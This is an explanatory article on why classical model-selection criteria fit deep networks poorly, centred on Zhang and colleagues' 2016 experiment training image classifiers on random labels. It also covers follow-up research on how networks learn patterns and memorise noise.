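# Model selection for deep networks: why classical criteria struggle and what the random-label experiment of 2016 showed

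## Fitting, predicting and choosing between models

Model selection is the statistical task of choosing one model from several candidates using limited data. For example, a forecaster may have to choose between a straight line and a curve, or an engineer between a small neural network and a large one. The model that fits the existing data most closely often doesn't predict new data best, because a flexible model can fit noise in the sample along with the underlying pattern. Since the 1970s, statisticians have had standard criteria that weigh closeness of fit against complexity. Deep neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples. They poorly match the assumptions behind these criteria, yet many of them predict well.

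### Training error, test error and the gap

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". It learns from examples, which are inputs paired with their correct labels. The usual theory assumes that all examples, old and new, come independently from one fixed source. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, call this a substantial assumption, but not one that the puzzle of deep learning depends on.

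The training error is the share of mistakes on the examples used to fit the classifier. The test error is the share of mistakes on fresh examples from the same source, and the generalisation gap is the difference:

generalisation gap = test error − training error

A small gap is not the same as success. Someone who guesses at random among ten equally common labels is wrong about 90% of the time on old and new examples alike, and so has a gap of roughly zero. (Usage varies: some authors write "generalisation error" for the test error and others for the gap.)

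Practitioners cannot measure the error over the whole source, so they estimate it from examples kept out of training. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that this is valid because the classifier is fixed before it is tested on those examples, which makes measuring its error an ordinary problem of estimating an average. With 10,000 held-out examples and a true error of 14%, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.35 percentage points. This reasoning does not apply to the training error, because the fitting procedure chose the classifier for its performance on the training examples.

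### Log loss and likelihood

Counting a classifier's mistakes ignores how confident it was in each prediction. Most modern classifiers return a probability for every label, and the log loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The loss is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label gives a loss of 0.105 nats (0.15 bits), while a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6 nats (6.6 bits). Spreading the probability evenly over ten labels gives a loss of 2.30 nats (3.32 bits) on every example, or about 115,000 nats (166,000 bits) over 50,000 examples. The total in bits is roughly the length of the message needed to send the correct labels with a code based on those probabilities.

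The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to all the observed labels together. For independent examples, this is the product of the probabilities of the individual labels. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the total log loss is the negative log-likelihood, and lowering the loss raises the likelihood. The same approach works for predicting numbers. Wilson (2025) notes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that if the noise around the prediction follows a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, the negative log-likelihood is the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant.

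### A network and its training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The input passes through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer turns the scores into probabilities. The architecture, which is the arrangement of the units and their connections, determines the model class, the set of all functions that the network can express as its weights vary. Training selects one function from that class, called the fitted model.

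The standard method of training is stochastic gradient descent. It begins from random weights $w$ and draws a small batch $B$ of training examples. It then computes the gradient of the average loss on the batch, meaning the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short step the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \nabla_w \, \ell_i(w)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. One pass through the training set is an epoch, and training usually takes many. The loop never uses the test error. For a deep network, many settings of the weights predict well, so the loss alone does not determine the final weights.

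### Overfitting and the U-shaped curve

To see what can go wrong, suppose that the true rule is $y = x$ and that every observation is off by 0.5, up or down with equal probability. At $x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4$, the errors happen to be up, down, up, down and up, so the observed values are 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 4.5. The table shows the results of fitting polynomials of increasing degree to these points by least squares and testing them on new observations halfway between the points, with noise of the same size.

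| Degree | Parameters | Mean squared error on the five points | Expected squared error on fresh points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.24 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.60 |

The error on the training points never rises as the degree increases, because each class contains the one before it. (The cubic fits no better than the quadratic only because this pattern of noise is symmetric.) With five parameters for five points, the quartic fits every observation exactly, including the noise, which is called interpolation. To do this, it swings between the points. At $x = 0.5$, where the true value is 0.5, the quartic gives −0.31 and the straight line gives 0.6. Degree 0 underfits because it misses the slope, and degree 4 overfits.

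Larger examples show the same pattern. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) fits polynomials to samples from a noisy cosine and finds degree 1 too stiff, degree 15 too unstable and degree 5 about right. *A Short Introduction to Model Selection, Kolmogorov Complexity and Minimum Description Length* (2010) uses 300 training points and 3,000 test points from the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system. The best polynomial has degree 43. From degree 44 the test error climbs very fast, and it soon exceeds the error from predicting the average of the training points everywhere. So the right complexity need not be low, and a single extra degree can turn a good choice into a terrible one.

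The textbook account of these cases uses two quantities, which describe how a prediction behaves over many possible training sets. Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth, and variance is the scatter of the predictions around their own average. For squared error,

expected test error = bias² + variance + noise

where the last term is the part that no model can remove. A richer class usually has less bias and more variance. If the first effect dominates early and the second later, a plot of test error against complexity has the shape of a U, with the best model at the bottom.

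In *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, Neal (2019) traces the idea to 1952, when the statistician Ulf Grenander wrote of an "uncertainty principle", and credits Stuart Geman and colleagues with applying it to neural networks in 1992. Their experiments on handwritten digits produced clear U-curves for two older methods, nearest neighbours and kernel regression, but much less clear results for neural networks. Variance fell over roughly the last two thirds of the range of network sizes, which Geman's group attributed to training problems. Neal also points out that the equation above does not by itself imply a trade-off, since it allows bias and variance to fall together.

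The U-curve nevertheless became standard teaching. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) quote a leading textbook's corollary that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data". Their experiments show, however, that test error can fall again after the rise in the U-curve.

### Parameters, capacity and simplicity

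"Complexity" on the horizontal axis of that curve can mean at least three things: the number of parameters, the richness of the model class, or the simplicity of the one model that training returns. For the polynomials, all three seem to change together, which is probably why they are easy to confuse.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is the best-known measure of a class's richness, or capacity. It is the largest number of points that can be arranged so that, for every possible way of labelling them +1 or −1, some member of the class produces that labelling. Straight lines in the plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but never four points in all sixteen, so their dimension is three. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) observes that the dimension of such linear classifiers equals their number of parameters.

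A family with a single parameter breaks the link. Let the classifier return +1 when $\sin(ax)$ is positive and −1 otherwise, with $a$ as the only adjustable number. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, credits the example to E. Levin and J. S. Denker. Put the points at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, choose any labels at all, and set

$$a = \pi \Big( 1 + \sum_{i \,:\, y_i = -1} 10^i \Big)$$

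where $y_i$ is the label of the point $10^{-i}$. For the labels −1, +1, −1 this gives $a = \pi(1 + 10 + 1000) = 1011\pi$. At the three points $ax$ is then $101.1\pi$, $10.11\pi$ and $1.011\pi$. Whole turns of $2\pi$ make no difference to a sine, so what counts is $1.1\pi$, $0.11\pi$ and $1.011\pi$, where the sine is negative, positive and negative, as required.

The proof in LORIA's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* shows why some value of $a$ always fits the labels. At the point $10^{-j}$, the terms for points further down the list become even multiples of $\pi$ and drop out. The point's own term, present only if its label is −1, adds exactly $\pi$ and flips the sign, and the remaining terms add up to something strictly between 0 and $\pi$. The argument holds for any number of points, so the capacity is infinite. Capacity concerns only the most favourable arrangement of points,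 so this does not mean the family can label every set freely. Burges shows that for four equally spaced points, no value of $a$ gives the labels +1, +1, −1, +1.

Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, builds a smooth function with one parameter, $a$, that reproduces any data set to any chosen accuracy, including small colour images. The digits of $a$ store the data without compressing them, so 1,000 values at 8 bits each need about 2,400 decimal digits. The function cannot predict what comes next. The number of parameters in a model therefore doesn't measure how precisely each one has to be specified.

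The simplicity of a fitted model is separate from the capacity of its class. The class of quartics in the table contains every straight line, and a different rule for choosing among quartics could have selected one. Wilson does this on a larger scale with a polynomial of degree 150, adding to the loss a penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ with $\gamma > 1$, where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$. The penalty weighs the coefficients of high powers more heavily, so the model fits data that lie on a line with something close to a line, although it can also fit pure noise perfectly. Conversely, a class of only two wildly oscillating curves has hardly any capacity, but neither curve is simple.

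*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) stresses a clear advantage of capacity as a measure, which is that it belongs to the class of functions and does not change when someone describes the same functions with different parameters. The simplicity of a single model does depend on the description, since a function that is short to write in one language may be long in another. Sterkenburg and colleagues also argue that the theorems linking simplicity to a small generalisation gap concern classes, and that no comparable theorem exists for individual models. Wilson in effect replies that guarantees for individual models have existed for decades, provided that one fixes each function's weight or code length in advance. Both can be right about the mathematics. They disagree about how much of the explanation the choice of code or weighting has already assumed.

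### Choosing with one data set

The aim of model selection is to use one data set to pick, from several candidates, the model with the lowest error or loss on fresh examples. Training error cannot identify that model, because among nested classes the largest always fits the training data at least as well as the others.

One solution is to fit every candidate on one part of the data and compare them on another. This needs almost no theory, but the examples held back for comparison can't be used for fitting, which hurts when data are scarce. When many candidates are compared, the winner's score is also partly due to luck. *Dive into Deep Learning* therefore recommends splitting the data into three parts: one for fitting, one for choosing and one for the final measurement.

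Another way to choose between models is to fit each one to all the data and add a penalty for complexity to its training loss. There are three established approaches to setting the penalty. Akaike's criterion adds one nat per parameter to the total log loss, to correct for how far fitting lowers the training loss below the loss on new data. Bayesian model comparison ranks models by their marginal likelihood, which is the probability they give the training data when averaged over a prior distribution on the weights. The Bayesian information criterion approximates this with a penalty that depends on the number of parameters and the number of examples. Minimum description length selects the model that encodes the data in the fewest bits, including the bits needed to describe the model.

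A single network can serve as a test case for all of them. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of Inception, an image-recognition architecture that slides small grids of weights of different sizes across the picture in parallel. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and ships, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Their network has 1,649,402 parameters, or about 33 for every training image, which makes it heavily overparameterised.

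The quartic above needed one parameter per point to interpolate. For a problem with ten classes, Belkin and colleagues would expect interpolation to take about ten parameters per example, or 500,000 here. The network has more than three times that many. Trained with no explicit penalty on its weights, it classified every training image correctly and misclassified 14.25% of the held-out images, compared with 90% for random guessing. The same architecture, with the same training settings, can also fit randomly assigned labels.

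## The 2016 experiment: training networks on random labels

Statisticians use randomisation tests to check whether a pattern in data is real. They shuffle the data so that any true association disappears, run the same analysis again and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks. They replaced every training label in an image dataset with a random one and trained the same networks again. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "airplane", and nothing in the picture helps to predict that label, so no method can beat chance on new images. The group thought that training might fail to converge or slow down substantially, and was surprised by how little training changed.

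### Data, networks and settings

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10. The group cropped each image to its central 28 by 28 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each cropped image consists of 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 numbers. Besides the small Inception network, the group trained a small version of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 competition on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. They also trained two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. One MLP had a single hidden layer of 512 units, and the other had three such layers. The single-layer MLP has 2,352 × 512 weights leading into the hidden layer, 512 × 10 leading out of it and one offset for each of its 522 units, for a total of 1,209,866 parameters.

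For a larger test, the group trained the full-sized Inception V3 architecture on a version of ImageNet with 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes.

On CIFAR-10, the researchers trained the networks using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, in which each step also carries over part of the previous one (here 90%). The learning rate started at 0.1 for Inception and 0.01 for the other networks, and fell by 5% after every epoch. The researchers chose these settings for the true labels and did not adjust them for the random ones. Each image kept the same random label in every epoch, so the networks had a fixed set of labels to memorise.

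Random labels were one of six conditions:

| Condition | What the group changed | What a network could still learn about fresh images |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | Nothing | Everything in the original data |
| Partly corrupted labels | With probability $p$, each label becomes a random class | Less and less as $p$ rises |
| Random labels | Every label becomes a random class | Nothing |
| Shuffled pixels | One fixed rearrangement of the pixels, the same for all training and test images | The same information, with neighbouring pixels scattered |
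| Random pixels | A different rearrangement for each image | Very little, since only the mix of pixel values survives |
| Gaussian noise | Random numbers replace the pixels, with the mean and variance of the real images | Nothing |

### What the networks fitted

The Inception network reached zero training error in all six conditions. The next table compares each CIFAR-10 network's results on true and random labels, with weight decay, augmentation and other explicit safeguards against overfitting switched off. The second row shows Inception without batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of units within each training batch.

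| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100% | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
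| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All the scores in the last column are consistent with guessing, since the standard error at 10% accuracy is 0.3 percentage points. For Inception, the generalisation gap rises from 14.25 to 90.22 points, although the two runs use the same architecture, number of parameters and training settings.

The table also shows that networks that memorise equally well can differ greatly in how well they predict. The three-layer MLP has slightly more parameters than Inception and fits both true and random labels perfectly, but when trained on true labels it classifies only 52% of new images correctly, compared with 86% for Inception.

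On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of the random labels, or about 1.22 million of them. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The researchers had not tuned any settings for this run and thought some tuning would probably bring the training accuracy to 100%.

Zhang and colleagues published these results without error bars. This hardly matters for a contrast between 86% and 10%, but it does for some of the comparisons below, where the differences are less than a percentage point.

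### Training time and partly corrupted labels

Networks take 1.5 to 3.5 times as long to fit random labels as true labels, according to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 essay on the experiment. At first the loss barely falls, because the network's predictions are badly wrong on labels that have no relation to one another or to the images. After several passes through the same fixed labels, the network begins to fit them and then converges quickly.

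Networks took longer to start converging on photographs with random labels than on random pixels or Gaussian noise. Zhang's group suggests that this is because noise images are further apart from each other than photographs of the same kind of object. Two pictures of ships look alike, so a network needs finer distinctions to label one a frog and the other a truck.

Other runs corrupted only some of the labels, replacing each with a random class with probability $p$. A random class is correct a tenth of the time, so at $p = 0.5$ about 55% of the labels were still right. The networks took longer to fit the training set as $p$ rose, but they reached zero training error at every level of corruption, so training error did not indicate how much of the data was noise. Test error rose steadily, from about 14% for Inception with clean labels towards 90% as $p$ approached 1. At intermediate levels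 the networks still predicted better than chance, so they had learned the pattern in the correct labels while also memorising the wrong ones.

### Switching regularisers on and off

A regulariser is anything added to training to limit overfitting. In the classical account, it confines training to a simpler part of a model class that would otherwise be too rich. Zhang's group tested whether removing the regularisers would ruin deep networks' predictions and whether leaving them on would prevent the networks from memorising random labels, as should both happen if that account explained the networks' success.

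They examined three explicit regularisers. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights small. Dropout sets a random selection of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step. Data augmentation alters the training images at random, for example by cropping them or changing their brightness, while keeping their labels. The results for Inception V3 on ImageNet with true labels were as follows:

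| Augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| Yes | No | No | 92.33% | 72.95% |
| No | No | Yes | 90.60% | 67.18% |
| No | No | No | 99.53% | 59.80% |

Without any of the three regularisers, the network still classifies almost 60% of new images correctly, when guessing would give 0.1%. The group concluded that regularisers are unlikely to be the fundamental reason such networks generalise. The table supports this conclusion, but regularisers still matter, since removing them nearly doubles the test error, from 22% to 40%. Most of the benefit comes from augmentation, which on its own recovers 13 of the 18 lost percentage points, while weight decay on its own recovers 7. Unlike the other two, augmentation adds outside knowledge, namely that a cropped or darkened picture of a dog still shows a dog.

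The effects on CIFAR-10 were smaller. Random cropping raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.31%, and weight decay alone raised it to 86.03%. Using both gave 89.05%, slightly less than cropping alone. For the single-layer MLP, weight decay lowered test accuracy from 50.51% to 50.39%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Some features of training can act as regularisers even though they add no penalty. One is early stopping, which ends training when held-out accuracy is at its best. On ImageNet without regularisers, the best test accuracy during training was 63.16%, against 59.80% at the end. With weight decay alone, the best was 72.57%, against 67.18%. These gains are somewhat optimistic, because the group chose the stopping point using the same test set that supplied the score. On CIFAR-10 they saw no benefit from stopping early. Another such feature is batch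 normalisation, which made training more stable. Removing it from Inception lowered test accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points.

Regularisers mostly did not stop networks from memorising random labels. With the usual amount of weight decay, Inception and the three-layer MLP still fitted all the random CIFAR-10 labels, and the single-layer MLP fitted 99.21% of them. Inception fitted 99.93% with random cropping and 99.28% with random flips and rotations of up to 25 degrees. For these two runs, however, the group trained for more epochs and changed a decay factor from 0.95 to 0.999. (The appendix calls it the weight decay factor, but 0.95 is the learning-rate decay factor in the main set-up.) On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 87.81% of the random labels with weight decay, and 91.18% with both weight decay and dropout.

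AlexNet was the exception, because with weight decay it failed to converge on random labels but still fitted the true labels perfectly. Weight decay can't account for much of AlexNet's test accuracy with true labels, though, since it raised that accuracy only from 76.07% to 77.36%. Weights that fit the random labels may also exist even though training with weight decay didn't find them.

The group's summary was that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error".

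### Why 2n + d weights can fit any labels

The experiments show that training finds weights that fit random labels. Zhang's group also proved that for any $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions and any $n$ target values, there is a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights that produces exactly those values at those points. The network uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero.

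The network computes

$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(a \cdot x - b_j,\ 0)$$

The vector $a$ contains $d$ numbers. There are also $n$ thresholds $b_j$ and $n$ output weights $w_j$, so the total is $2n + d$ parameters.

1. **Project the points onto a line.** Choose a direction $a$ so that the projections $x_i = a \cdot z_i$ of the data points $z_i$ are all different. Two points share a projection only if $a$ is perpendicular to the difference between them. A finite number of pairs rules out only a thin set of directions, so almost any $a$ will do. Number the points in the order of their projections.
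2. **Place the thresholds.** Put one threshold just before each projection, so that $b_1 < x_1 < b_2 < x_2 < \dots < b_n < x_n$. Unit $j$ then outputs zero at every point before the $j$-th, and a positive number at the $j$-th point and all later ones.
3. **Solve for the output weights, one at a time.** Only the first unit is active at the first point, so the first target value determines $w_1$. The first two units are active at the second point, and since $w_1$ is already known, the second target determines $w_2$. The process continues to the last point. Each new weight affects only its own point and later ones, so it never disturbs a value that the network already fits.

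In matrix form, the third step solves $y = Aw$ with $A_{ij} = \max(x_i - b_j, 0)$. The entries of $A$ above the diagonal are zero and those on the diagonal are positive, so there is exactly one solution.

Suppose, for example, that three data points project to 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are 1, 0 and 1. The equations are

$$
\begin{aligned}
0.5\,w_1 &= 1 \\
1.5\,w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 &= 0 \\
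2.5\,w_1 + 1.5\,w_2 + 0.5\,w_3 &= 1
\end{aligned}
$$

The first equation gives $w_1 = 2$. The second becomes $3 + 0.5\,w_2 = 0$, so $w_2 = -6$. The third becomes $5 - 9 + 0.5\,w_3 = 1$, so $w_3 = 10$. If the labels change to 0, 1 and 1, the direction and the thresholds can stay the same, and the output weights become 0, 2 and −4.

A perfect fit of this kind gives no information about the output at other points. Every label is 0 or 1, but with the first set of labels the output is 2 at a projection of 1.5, −2 at 2.5 and 7 at 4.

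For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, $n$ is 50,000 and $d$ is 2,352. If the numbers 0 to 9 stand for the ten classes, 102,352 weights are enough to fit any labelling of the training set. The small Inception network has 16 times as many. An earlier construction by Roi Livni and colleagues needed a number of weights proportional to $nd$, which is more than 100 million here. The two-layer network needs one hidden unit for each example, but the group also showed how to spread the construction over $k$ layers, each with a width proportional to $n/k$.

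The theorem proves that suitable weights exist in a network built for the purpose, but not that gradient descent would find them. It also does not apply directly to Inception or AlexNet. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* considers the theorem rather extraneous because the experimental results are so strong. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that a simple architecture with roughly two weights per example is enough for memorisation.

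### The random-label test

In 2021 *Communications of the ACM* republished the paper in revised form as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. In this version, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) turned the experiment into an explicit test for any measure that is supposed to explain generalisation. The test is to train the same network on true and on random labels and compute the measure in both cases. If the two values are the same, it cannot be a good measure of generalisation, because it fails to distinguish a case where generalisation is possible from one where it is impossible.

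Suppose a theory gives an upper limit on the generalisation gap using only what the two Inception runs on CIFAR-10 have in common. To be valid, the limit must be at least about 90 points, because that is the gap in the run with random labels. The same limit applies to the run with true labels, where the actual gap is about 14 points. For that run, it guarantees only that the test error is no more than about 90%, which is the error rate of random guessing.

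The number of parameters, the architecture and the learning rate fail this test because they are the same in both runs. The capacity of the model class and uniform stability also fail, because neither depends on how the data are labeled. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example can change the result in the worst case. Quantities computed from the trained weights, such as their overall size, can differ between the two runs, so one has to measure them.

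To explain why a network predicts well, a measure must separate real labels from random ones, but that is not enough. Training time separates them, since random labels take longer to fit, yet a long training time is not in itself a reason for poor predictions. A measure could also separate them and still not explain why Inception predicts so much better than an MLP when both learn from real labels.

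Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the experiment counts against a natural defence of the classical theory. The defence is that the full model class is irrelevant because training may only ever reach a small set of well-behaved functions. The capacity of that smaller set, which Zhang's group calls the effective capacity, could be low. If it were, the gap between training and test error would have to be small. Random labels force the test error to be high, so the training error would have to be high too, but it is close to zero. A version of the defence survives, in which the functions that training tends to reach depend on the labels. Training might find simple functions when they fit the data and complicated ones otherwise. But any theory of that kind has to take the data into account, and the standard capacity measures do not depend on the labels.

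The 2021 version is somewhat more careful than the original. In 2016 the group wrote that their observations rule out the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, Rademacher complexity (a measure of how well a class can fit random labels) and uniform stability as explanations. In 2021 they wrote that the observations rule out "several standard generalization bounds". *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* makes the related point that these bounds remain mathematically true despite the experiment. However, they are too loose to be informative about networks this large.

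Both versions also conclude that what makes these networks easy to train cannot be what makes them predict well, because gradient descent reaches zero training error whether or not there is a pattern to find.

### Earlier evidence and the reception of the paper

Part of the puzzle had already appeared two years earlier. In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained networks with a single hidden layer of varying width on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They reduced the images to 100 pixels and used no explicit regularisation. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, that is 32 × 110 = 3,520 weights for 50,000 training images. The test error continued to fall as more units were added, whereas the U-shaped curve predicts that it should have risen. The gap did not grow even when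 the networks had more parameters than training examples.

Using smaller training sets of 2,000 images, they then tested whether larger networks did better only because they could represent the true rule more accurately. They trained a very small network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and replaced all the labels in the data with its output. A network of that size could now represent the rule exactly, so larger ones had no advantage in that respect, but test error still fell as width increased. Next they tried to force overfitting by changing 5% of these labels at random. Test error kept falling as width increased beyond the point where the networks could fit every training label, including the wrong ones.

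Neyshabur and colleagues inferred that something other than the size of the network was limiting its complexity. They pointed out that most of the weight settings that fit the training data perfectly would predict very badly on new data, so training must somehow favour the ones that predict well. They guessed that it favours solutions with small weights. The randomness of stochastic gradient descent did not seem to be responsible, since a method that used all the data at every step gave almost identical results.

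The 2016 paper added scale and a much starker contrast. It raised the share of random labels from the earlier 5% to 100%, used architectures that practitioners relied on, and kept the training settings fixed. At the time, theorists had some hope of explaining deep learning by improving existing tools. One promising result was a proof that a network trained for few enough steps is uniformly stable. Two of its three authors, Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, also co-wrote the random-label paper, which argued that uniform stability cannot explain the success of networks trained for many passes over the data.

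Reviewers for the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations gave the paper by Zhang and colleagues scores of 10, 9 and 10. The summary review called the work "groundbreaking", and the conference gave it one of three best-paper awards. On the same public review page, however, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich wrote that the results were "completely unsurprising".

There is a good case for Dietterich's view. Researchers already knew that large networks can represent almost any function, and a model with 33 parameters per example and no regularisation might be expected to fit anything. But the existence of suitable weights does not imply that an ordinary training procedure will find them, with settings chosen for a different task and in only a few times the usual number of steps. More importantly, even someone who had predicted every result would still need to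 explain why the same procedure produces good predictions when trained on real labels, and the standard measures of capacity offered no explanation.

That question shaped much of the later theory, according to *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, a commentary published with the 2021 version. Random labels also became a common experimental tool. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses them to study a network that is learning real labels. The method gives each ImageNet training image an additional random label and adds a small output layer that is trained to predict this label from the network's internal features, without influencing the rest of the network. Because the random labels are unrelated to what the images show, the extra layer can succeed only if the features identify individual images. For an image classifier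 called ViT-B/32, it predicted about 70% of the random labels. It predicted almost none from the features of the first layer, and it also failed when the rest of the network had untrained, random weights.

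## How networks learn real patterns and memorise noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found clear differences between training on real data and training on noise. The two would look much alike if networks treated real data the way they treat random labels, storing each image with its label and predicting well on new images only because they resemble stored ones.

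### Training on real data and on noise

The group trained MLPs with two hidden layers on MNIST and a small AlexNet-style network on CIFAR-10. They used real data and, as in the 2016 experiment, data with random labels and data with Gaussian noise in place of the images.

If a network stores its examples one by one, no example should be much easier to learn than another. To check this, the researchers trained an MLP for a single epoch from 100 different random starting points and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples consistently right and others consistently wrong. With noise images, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. Real images with random labels fell in between, so the network was using some shared patterns even there.

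A second comparison measured how complicated the fitted function was. The group called a held-out image critical if they could change its predicted class by altering each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255. A large share of critical images means that many images lie close to a boundary between classes. On CIFAR-10, this share was higher for networks trained on either kind of noise than for those trained on real data. The measure therefore distinguishes networks trained on random labels from those trained on real ones, although a high value may be a symptom of fitting noise rather than the reason for poor predictions.

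The most informative runs mixed real and noisy examples, with noise making up 20% to 80% of the training set. When the noise was in the labels, held-out accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set. It then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels, and the share of critical images rose sharply. So the network learned common patterns first and memorised exceptions later. One possible reason, based on the gradient formula, is that examples that share a pattern push the weights in the same direction, while the pushes from unrelated labels largely cancel.

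Arpit and colleagues also varied the strength of several regularisers. Dropout best reduced networks' fit to random labels without lowering their accuracy on real ones, especially when combined with training on deliberately perturbed images. Zhang's group had found that the usual regularisers mostly fail to prevent memorisation. The two results are compatible because Arpit's group tried a wide range of strengths and concluded that regularisers mainly control how fast a network memorises.

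### What networks learn from random labels

Training on random labels can also help a network learn faster later. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained the image network VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, and then on 25,000 different images. Before the second round, they scaled the weights back to their original size, because training tends to enlarge weights, which can speed up later learning by itself. In one setting, the second round still went faster than training from fresh weights, whether the new labels were real or random.

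The explanation involves the principal components of the data, which are the perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary most, second most and so on. Maennel and colleagues proved that training on random labels aligns the first layer's weights with these directions. The proof assumes that the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero and that the initial weights favour no direction. It relies on symmetry, which is easiest to see when each component has a different variance:

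1. Use the principal components as axes. Reversing the sign of every input along one axis leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged.
2. Random labels have no connection to the inputs, so the distribution of labelled examples is also unchanged, as is that of the initial weights.
3. Gradient descent on the reversed data produces the same weights as before, but reversed along that axis. The distribution of trained weights must therefore have the same symmetry.
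4. Let $w_i$ and $w_j$ be a unit's weights along two different axes. Reversing axis $i$ changes the sign of the average of $w_i w_j$, but by step 3 the average stays the same. It must therefore be zero.

The weights are thus uncorrelated along the same axes as the data. Only their variance along each axis is left undetermined, and in the experiments this first rose and then fell as the data's variance along that axis increased.

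To check that alignment explains the faster training, the group drew new first-layer weights at random with the same covariance as the trained ones. In a small network, this reproduced almost all of the benefit. They also constructed starting weights for three layers from the statistics of the images, without training on random labels. After 100 training steps on real labels, test accuracy was 40%, compared with 31% from ordinary starting weights. After 1,000 steps, the gap had narrowed, with accuracies of 56% and 53%.

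With a different scale of initial weights and a different number of random classes, the earlier training slowed later learning instead. Units in the later layers had specialised for the first task, and many of them output zero for most images when the task changed. A ReLU that outputs zero passes no gradient back, so the network had fewer working units to train. Wider layers reduced the problem.

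In the VGG16 example, final test accuracy on real labels was lower after training on random labels, even where learning was faster. Alignment also occurs with real labels, probably because small patches of an image reveal little about its class. Since it occurs with both kinds of labels, alignment cannot by itself explain good predictions.

### When memorising lowers the test error

Learning patterns first does not rule out memorising real labels later. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a definition that makes this measurable. For a training example $x_i$ with label $y_i$,

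$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{prediction at } x_i \text{ is } y_i \mid \text{trained with example } i] - \Pr[\text{prediction at } x_i \text{ is } y_i \mid \text{trained without it}]$$

The value is near 0 for a typical photograph of a dog, which the network would recognise without training on it, and near 1 for a mislabelled photograph whose label the network predicts only after training on it. Its average over examples and training sets equals the expected generalisation gap. The gaps of Zhang's Inception network therefore correspond to an average memorisation of about 0.14 on true labels and 0.90 on random ones, which means the network does memorise real data, but far less than noise.

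Feldman argues that some of this memorisation is necessary for low test error. Classes consist of many subgroups, such as birds of different species seen from different angles, and a large share of these are rare. Many appear only once in the training set, and a learner may be unable to predict their labels from the other examples.

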